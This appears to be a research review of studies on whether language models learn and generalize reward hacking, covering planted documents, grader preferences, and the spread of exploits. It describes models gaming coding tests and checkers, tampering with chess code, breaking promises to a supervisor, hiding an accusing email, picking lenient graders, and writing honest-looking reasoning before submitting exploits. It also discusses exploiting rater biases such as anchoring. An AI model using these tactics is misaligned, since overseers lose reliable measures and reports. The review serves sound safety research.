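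An informal experiment from 2026, done over a couple of days, did include a group without documents. It used a Qwen3 model, prompts without hints, and two runs per group. Neither run without documents learned to exploit the tests, while the runs with documents exploited them more, at widely varying rates. But the models mostly used a simpler trick than the ones described in the documents.

That result doesn't fit well with the idea that the documents helped by supplying a method. They may instead have made the model more likely to consider cheating when a problem was hard, and it then found its own way to cheat. The difference may also have arisen because the runs without documents spent most of their training learning to keep their reasoning to the few sentences the prompt allowed. With only two runs per group, chance could account for much of the difference too.

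### The same knowledge in a prompt

Golechha and colleagues also supplied the knowledge through a prompt instead of the documents. The prompt described the exploits in plain English and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to exploit the tests at most settings of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Because of a configuration mistake, in some further runs the models had read the documents and also saw the descriptions in the prompt. All four models learned in these runs too, although the researchers say elsewhere that they could not get the larger GPT-OSS model to learn consistently. So GPT-OSS models that had failed to learn from the documents alone could learn once the prompt repeated the information.

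A description in the prompt makes it almost certain that the model will think of the exploit, the first of the two steps separated earlier (thinking of a tactic and carrying it out). A document from an earlier stage of training helps only if the model recalls it at the right moment. Even when asked about reward hacking, the models mentioned the planted exploits in fewer than a third of their answers, and an ordinary coding problem is a much weaker reminder. However, an instruction not to use an exploit also implies that the exploit might work, so reminding the model may not account for the prompt's whole effect.

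Knowledge of human biases is more like knowledge from documents, because users' questions rarely mention the biases. Psychology is also a tiny part of pretraining, while the documents about coding exploits were the only text in their stage of training. But pretraining text describes anchoring in many different wordings, and Berglund and colleagues found that such variety made planted facts usable.

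A model that never mentions a rater's weakness in its written reasoning may still be using its knowledge of that weakness. In some prompted runs with a penalty for leaving the starting policy, Olmo models wrote as though they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted an exploit. The prompt had described the exploits, so the models had been told about them. This effect of the penalty appeared in only a few runs.

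### Planted beliefs and later training

A model can also seem to accept a planted belief without that belief guiding its later learning. Models that learn to exploit coding tests, a form of reward hacking, can start to deceive and sabotage in unrelated situations. Earlier researchers had largely prevented this by adding a prompt during training that called the exploits acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to plant the same view before that training, using about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws.

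Llama 3.3 70B's answers suggested that it had accepted the view. It spoke well of reward hacking when questioned directly, continued to do so under hostile instructions and in debates, and rated its own exploits more favorably than the original model did. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding problems with flawed tests. Its average misconduct score after training ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents, so the documents seem to have made the side effect worse. A prompt expressing the same view, however, kept misconduct close to the level of models that had never learned to exploit the tests.

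The model with the documents did learn to exploit the tests faster. In nearly every run, it was exploiting them after 10 to 15 of the 24 steps. Jose and Stastny attribute this to both its knowledge of the exploits and its favorable view of them. But every model's prompts included hints about the exploits, so the models without the documents had that knowledge too. The favorable view is more likely to explain most of the extra speed. If so, the documents mainly made the model more willing to use an exploit it had already thought of.

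The same method worked when the planted idea did not conflict with anything the model had already learned. Jose and Stastny generated about 19,000 documents in which reward hackers judge right and wrong by consequences. Training the original model to exploit tests did not noticeably change its ethical reasoning. Reading the documents also had little effect by itself, but a model that had read them reasoned about consequences significantly more often after it was trained to exploit tests.

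The researchers conclude that documents on this scale can add a new association but do not easily override one from pretraining. They tested only one model in one environment, and reward hacking may be an unusual topic. If the conclusion holds more widely, documents that teach a model a new fact about raters could influence what it learns from feedback, but documents claiming that raters are immune to anchoring might change only its statements about raters.

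### Planting a grader's preference

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) finetuned two copies of a model on opposite claims about what a grader rewards. In one version, an automatic grader at OpenAI prefers one coding style and the company's leadership prefers another. In the other, the preferences are swapped. If both copies follow the grader, the model is responding to the grader's preference in particular and not just to whatever style it has read about.

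The researchers used documents instead of a prompt for two reasons. Many of the claims were false and implausible, so a model reading them in a prompt would probably not believe them. A capable model might also recognize a stated preference as a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

Some results come from checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its work only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership values honesty. With the preferences swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

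Reading that the grader rewards finished tasks did not make the late checkpoint less honest, since it had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. It seems to have already been acting as if only the finished task counted. Reading that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest.

The growing gap between the two versions suggests that reinforcement learning itself can strengthen the link between knowing what a grader rewards and acting on it. The same trend appeared in coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and found that none explained the trend. But these results all come from a single training run.

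Models trained to cheat on coding tests also became more responsive to the grader. On short programming tasks, the researchers compared how often GPT-OSS-120B used a certain way of building lists when the grader supposedly liked it and when the grader supposedly disliked it. The average difference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention the cheats these models had learned.

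The ordinary GPT-OSS-120B could thus act on planted knowledge of a grader, even though it did not learn to use the planted coding exploits in the experiment by Golechha and colleagues. A style of writing lists is harmless and comes up in many programs, so the model had many chances to use it and little reason not to. Højmark and colleagues had also adjusted the finetuning to make the planted facts easier to recall. Their early models could state the facts when asked but often failed to recall them during a task, and this remained a problem in some environments.

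This study did not use reinforcement learning after giving the model the documents, so it measured whether the model used its knowledge immediately, not whether the knowledge helped it learn. It also used a program as the rater. The same is true of a 2025 study by Marks and others that planted beliefs about what reward models prefer, which Højmark and colleagues cite as closely related to their own.

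A stated preference is also easier to use than a bias. A model that reads that the grader rewards a certain style only has to write in that style, but one that reads that people defer to experts has to infer that its own rater will do so, that the score will reflect this, and that mentioning experts would suit the answer at hand. GPT-3 had trouble combining even two facts.

### Why a human bias is a harder target

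A coding exploit that passes the tests gets full reward every time, so on a hard problem a single use can produce a strong update in its favor. By contrast, in the earlier example, answers with the phrase "experts agree" had an average advantage of only about 0.24 standard deviations, and any one of them could easily score below average for some other reason.

One can estimate how many uses it takes for such a small advantage to stand out. If the scores of individual answers vary by about one standard deviation, the average over n uses has a standard error of 1/√n. For 0.24 to be twice the standard error, n has to be

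(2 / 0.24)² ≈ 69.

With 256 responses per training step, a phrase reaches 69 uses after about 14 steps if it appears in 2% of responses, and after about 270 steps if it appears in 0.1%. Training updates favor the phrase on average from the start, before its advantage is statistically significant, but a few unlucky scores could eliminate a rare phrase early.

A document about a coding exploit can also supply nearly all the code for it, and the model can add the same few lines to almost any program. A definition of anchoring gives the model nothing to copy, so it has to work out a suitable number for each question. For both reasons, a model that learns to use a planted coding exploit within a short training run might take much longer to exploit a human bias it knows equally well.

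In another respect, the coding experiments may exaggerate the value of knowledge, because models without the documents never used the planted exploits. A model could come up with a phrase like "experts agree" during training without any documents. The coding results apply better to elaborate tactics that a model would hardly ever produce by accident.

Current models already know the famous biases, so more documents about anchoring would probably add little. An invented bias would make a cleaner experiment. Researchers could train one model on documents claiming that raters at a certain company prefer answers that mention a season of the year, and a second model on the same number of documents about some other habit. They would then train both models on simulated ratings that slightly favor answers that mention a season.

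The documents would probably make the informed model mention seasons more often from the start, just as the descriptions of Pangolin made German more likely. Researchers could run the comparison once with that difference and once after finetuning the second model to mention seasons equally often. If the informed model learned faster only in the first comparison, its knowledge would have helped by raising its propensity to mention seasons. If it still learned faster from an equal start, it would be using the knowledge in another way, such as working out which answers had room for a season and which raters would notice.

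## How far a learned exploit spreads

A model that has learned to write "experts agree" to get a higher rating might also start mentioning agencies that charge $5,000 before it recommends $800 for a logo, even though it has never been rewarded for using numbers that way. The two exploits use different wording and suit different questions. They share only their effect on the rater, so a model could generalize from one to the other through an idea such as "say what the rater favors". Knowledge of biases could matter more here than at any earlier step, because it would give the model many ways to apply that idea.

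Learning one exploit can also make a model more likely to use similar ones. Rewarding a model for writing "experts agree" probably makes it more likely to write "studies show" too, because the two phrases appear in similar sentences.

A simplified picture of training covers both cases. Suppose that the log-odds of using a tactic are a weighted sum of the tactic's features inside the model, and that reward increases the weights of those features. If training on one tactic raises its log-odds by s, it raises the log-odds of another tactic by

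c × s,

where c measures how many features the two share. These could be features of wording, or a single feature such as "pleases the rater". Raising "experts agree" from 2% of answers to 72%, as in an earlier example, takes an s of about 4.8. If c is 0.1, a convenient number that used to appear in 0.1% of answers would then appear in 0.16%. If c is 0.5, it would appear in about 1.1%, and its exposure to reward would be about eleven times as high.

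Nobody seems to have measured c for two human biases. The experiments below instead involve coding loopholes, grading rules stated in the prompt, and automatic judges of trivia answers.

### New loopholes in familiar tasks

The roughly 750 coding problems in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* allow 26 types of exploit. The easiest is to insert a particular string as a comment. In one of the harder types, the checker computes the expected results from the same inputs it gives the program, so the program can replace those inputs with a case it can already answer. Each problem description contains a hint, disguised as something like a log or an error message, from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit.

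EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, finetuned models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13 types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%.

By this measure, the two models were equally able to find new exploits but differed greatly in how readily they used them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used about seven-tenths as many exploits as it found when asked, while Qwen used less than one-seventh as many. Finetuning had mostly made the models more reliable at finding exploits they could already find on request. In GPT-OSS, it also produced a general tendency to use them.

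EleutherAI had first tried reinforcement learning, mainly on the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. These models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to. Some apparent exploits were honest attempts with faulty code that happened to pass weak tests. The team suspects that Qwen's slow learning and its low rate of unprompted exploits have the same cause, but it had not yet trained GPT-OSS the same way.

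GPT-OSS failed to learn the coding exploits that Golechha and colleagues planted through documents, but it generalized readily from EleutherAI's worked examples. A model's propensity to use exploits may change more when it sees them carried out than when it reads about them.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a Qwen model carried exploitation over to new problems. Models learned during training to override the program that checked their answers. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, they instead wrote the expected results of the visible tests directly into their code. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed those tests looked like exploits. The rate for Qwen3-8B was 3% after finetuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

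The paper interprets the change of technique as a sign that the models had learned a disposition to exploit rewards. This is reasonable, since the two techniques share little code. But both techniques pass tests without solving the problem, so a model that had simply become less inclined to solve problems properly might produce either one without needing any idea of what the grader favors.

### From announced rules to other graders

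In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested whether a learned exploit spreads beyond code. Their training data was 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 harmless tasks. In each, a user asked for something like an email or a summary and explained how they would evaluate it, such as by checking for polite phrases or short sentences. The example answer did well on that check but was otherwise poor. The researchers filtered out harmful and dishonest answers, then finetuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two Qwen3 models on the rest.

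The trained models scored above both baselines on five of seven tests. Two of the tests used new examples from the same dataset, and three called for similar tricks, such as repeating a key phrase. In the last two, the model could write its own reward function or choose who would grade its work. The trained models tended to write functions that gave the maximum score, and to choose graders who were likely to overlook poor answers.

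Choosing an undiscerning grader is fairly close to exploiting a human weakness, though it takes no skill at influencing anyone. It also suggests that the models learned something broader than a habit of repeating phrases. But every training dialogue stated its scoring rule, so the models may have learned the general idea that whatever determines the score is the real instruction. A model can learn that without knowing anything about people.

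Taylor and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play chess in an environment where it could tamper with the game's code. After training, it tried to tamper in 94% of games, even when nobody had suggested it. However, when explicitly told to cheat, it had a success rate of only 8%, down from 27% before training. The researchers suspect that training on single replies made it worse at multi-step tasks, because a control model finetuned on ordinary answers had a similar problem. In EleutherAI's study, by contrast, Qwen 3 32B became better at exploits with little change in its propensity to use them.

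In an older experiment, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*) studied the reasoning that might connect different exploits. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In two sets, the model scored by agreeing with a user's opinion or factual mistake. In the third, it scored by telling a person what they already believed instead of what had happened. The questions in the fourth listed the points the grader would give for each option. The model reasoned privately before answering, and the researchers repeatedly finetuned it on the best-scoring of five attempts at each question.

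After 15 rounds, the model used exploits 2.6 times as often on four other sets of questions. The smallest increase was 1 percentage point, for hiding an email that accused the model of misconduct. The largest was 19 points, for choosing a useless program that passed the listed tests over a sound one that failed a faulty test. In its private reasoning, the model also referred more often to the grader's or user's beliefs and to how its answer would be evaluated. This is what one would expect if training had reinforced an idea like "say what the rater favors".

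Other results from the same work suggest that exploits spread more between similar questions. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues finetuned the model only on answers that agreed with users' opinions, exploits became more common on every other set except the email and programming questions, which the researchers considered the least similar. The 19-point rise in the main experiment may come partly from the questions with listed points, because the programming questions also told the model how it would be scored.

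Some of the 2.6-fold rise may also come from finetuning in general. In a related experiment, even training on helpful and honest answers made exploits more common in most settings. And the model didn't have to invent exploits in these tests, because each one was an option it could pick.

### Learning what a grader accepts

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked what a coding model could report about its grader during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on problems with three available exploits: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the program early, and changing the test settings. At each stage, they showed the model the same set of programs and asked whether each program solved its problem, whether the tests would accept it, and, if the program was wrong, how it got past the tests. Two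 other models scored the replies.

The model passed the researchers' threshold for judging whether a program was correct at about step 27, for predicting whether the tests would accept it at step 47, and for explaining exploits at step 103. Exploits became frequent only around step 164, after the model had passed all three thresholds, but it had used some exploits before it could explain them. In an example from step 40, it returned an object that equals anything and described this as a proper solution. By step 140, it wrote that the program didn't solve the problem but that the tests would still accept it.

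At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and blocked two of the three exploits in each copy. The remaining exploit soon accounted for 85% to 91% of exploits, and each copy got better at explaining it 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more often. But all three exploits had earned rewards earlier in training, so each copy may have gone back to a tactic it had already practiced. The result is therefore weaker evidence of spread than a new exploit would have been.

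When another copy of the model trained on a complete set of tests, its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its ability to explain the exploits barely changed. Once the flawed tests were restored, the rate climbed back to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Knowing about the exploits may have helped the model relearn them faster, but so may remaining traces of the habit.

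The clearest sign of a shared mechanism comes from the model's internal activity. Removing the patterns associated with high scores on the three questions lowered the rate of exploits by 26 percentage points and hardly affected coding accuracy when no grader was involved. Removing them also made ordinary failures more common, so the patterns were not specific to cheating.

### Twelve verdicts and a whole category

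The effects of a grading error can spread widely even when the model has no information about why the grader made it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B in 814 runs to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" half a point. Each run used 750 questions for training and others for testing. The results concern refusals and the form of answers, not attempts to influence a person.

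What models learned from verdicts on single answers barely carried over to new questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After models were trained with this grader, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, about the rate expected by chance. Training with a grader that knew the right answers did little better, correcting about one additional answer in a hundred on new questions.

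The verdicts were very different for questions about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. Under strict settings, a Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers to these questions. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 such capitals it had known before, none of which had appeared in the training questions. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it had refused, so it was still able to answer but had become much less likely to.

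To find the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed copy of the rejections it had made under more lenient settings, and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals of former states when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the results of the two groups did not overlap. For present-day countries, the refusal rates were 0% and 2%, respectively.

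The researchers set the 12 verdicts by hand, so they reflected no judge's bias that Llama could have known about. Ordinary reinforcement is enough to produce the spread. Suppose Llama answers a question about Yugoslavia eight times, sometimes with "Belgrade" and sometimes with "I don't know". If the grader rejects "Belgrade", the refusals score above average. Training then strengthens the link between refusing and the features of the question, including that the country no longer exists. Questions about other former countries share that feature, so Llama becomes more likely to refuse those too.

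For several kinds of grading error, Yue and Vance divided the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions. This ratio roughly corresponds to c, but it compares questions rather than tactics.

| Grading error | Share that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rejecting right answers to a random half of each kind of question | 0.04 |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
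| A strict judge's own rejections of right answers | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejecting most right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The form of an answer carries over well because it doesn't depend on the question. In one run without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, a smaller model answered 590 of 718 new questions with a single invented sentence that its judge accepted. A model could likewise add "experts agree" to almost any answer. The $5,000 figure is much harder to reuse because it wouldn't help with a question about rice. A model would first have to learn something more general, such as naming a high price before recommending a lower one.

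The trained models could also be more extreme than their judges. One judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, but the Llama models it trained refused 89% of the questions about former states and only 5% of the others. The half point for refusing explains part of this, since answering scores higher on average whenever the judge accepts more than half of the answers. It can't be the whole explanation, because a stricter list of verdicts, with just 4 of the 12 answers rejected, raised Llama's refusals from 31% to 85%, although answering those 12 questions would still have scored higher on average.

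### Knowledge of the world and knowledge of the rater

In the trivia experiment, Llama's knowledge of the world determined how far the refusals spread, though knowledge of a judge played no part. Questions about the capitals of Yugoslavia and Kazakhstan differ only in the country's name, so Llama could treat them differently only because it had learned something about the two countries. It is therefore slightly misleading to describe the spread as surface resemblance.

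Knowledge of biases could work in the same way. A model trained on a lot of psychology might represent "experts agree", a professor's title and a mention of Harvard as examples of the same thing, so rewarding one would make the others more common. Textbooks also discuss the authority effect alongside anchoring and framing, which might create a weaker link between all three. Exploits would then spread according to the textbook's categories, without any reasoning about what the rater favors.

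Researchers could tell these explanations apart by including a tactic that raters dislike. They could reward a model only for saying "experts agree" and then, before rewarding any other tactic, measure its use of phrases like "studies show", convenient numbers that raters like, and guilt trips that raters dislike.

- If only the similar phrases became more common, resemblance would be enough to explain the spread.
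- If all three did, the model would probably be treating them as one category of persuasion.
- If the phrases and the numbers became more common but the guilt trips did not, the model would more likely be relying on an idea of what raters favor.

The researchers would also need to check that the trained model could still produce all three tactics on request. The model might not use a tactic only because it had become worse at it, as GPT-4.1 became worse at cheating at chess.
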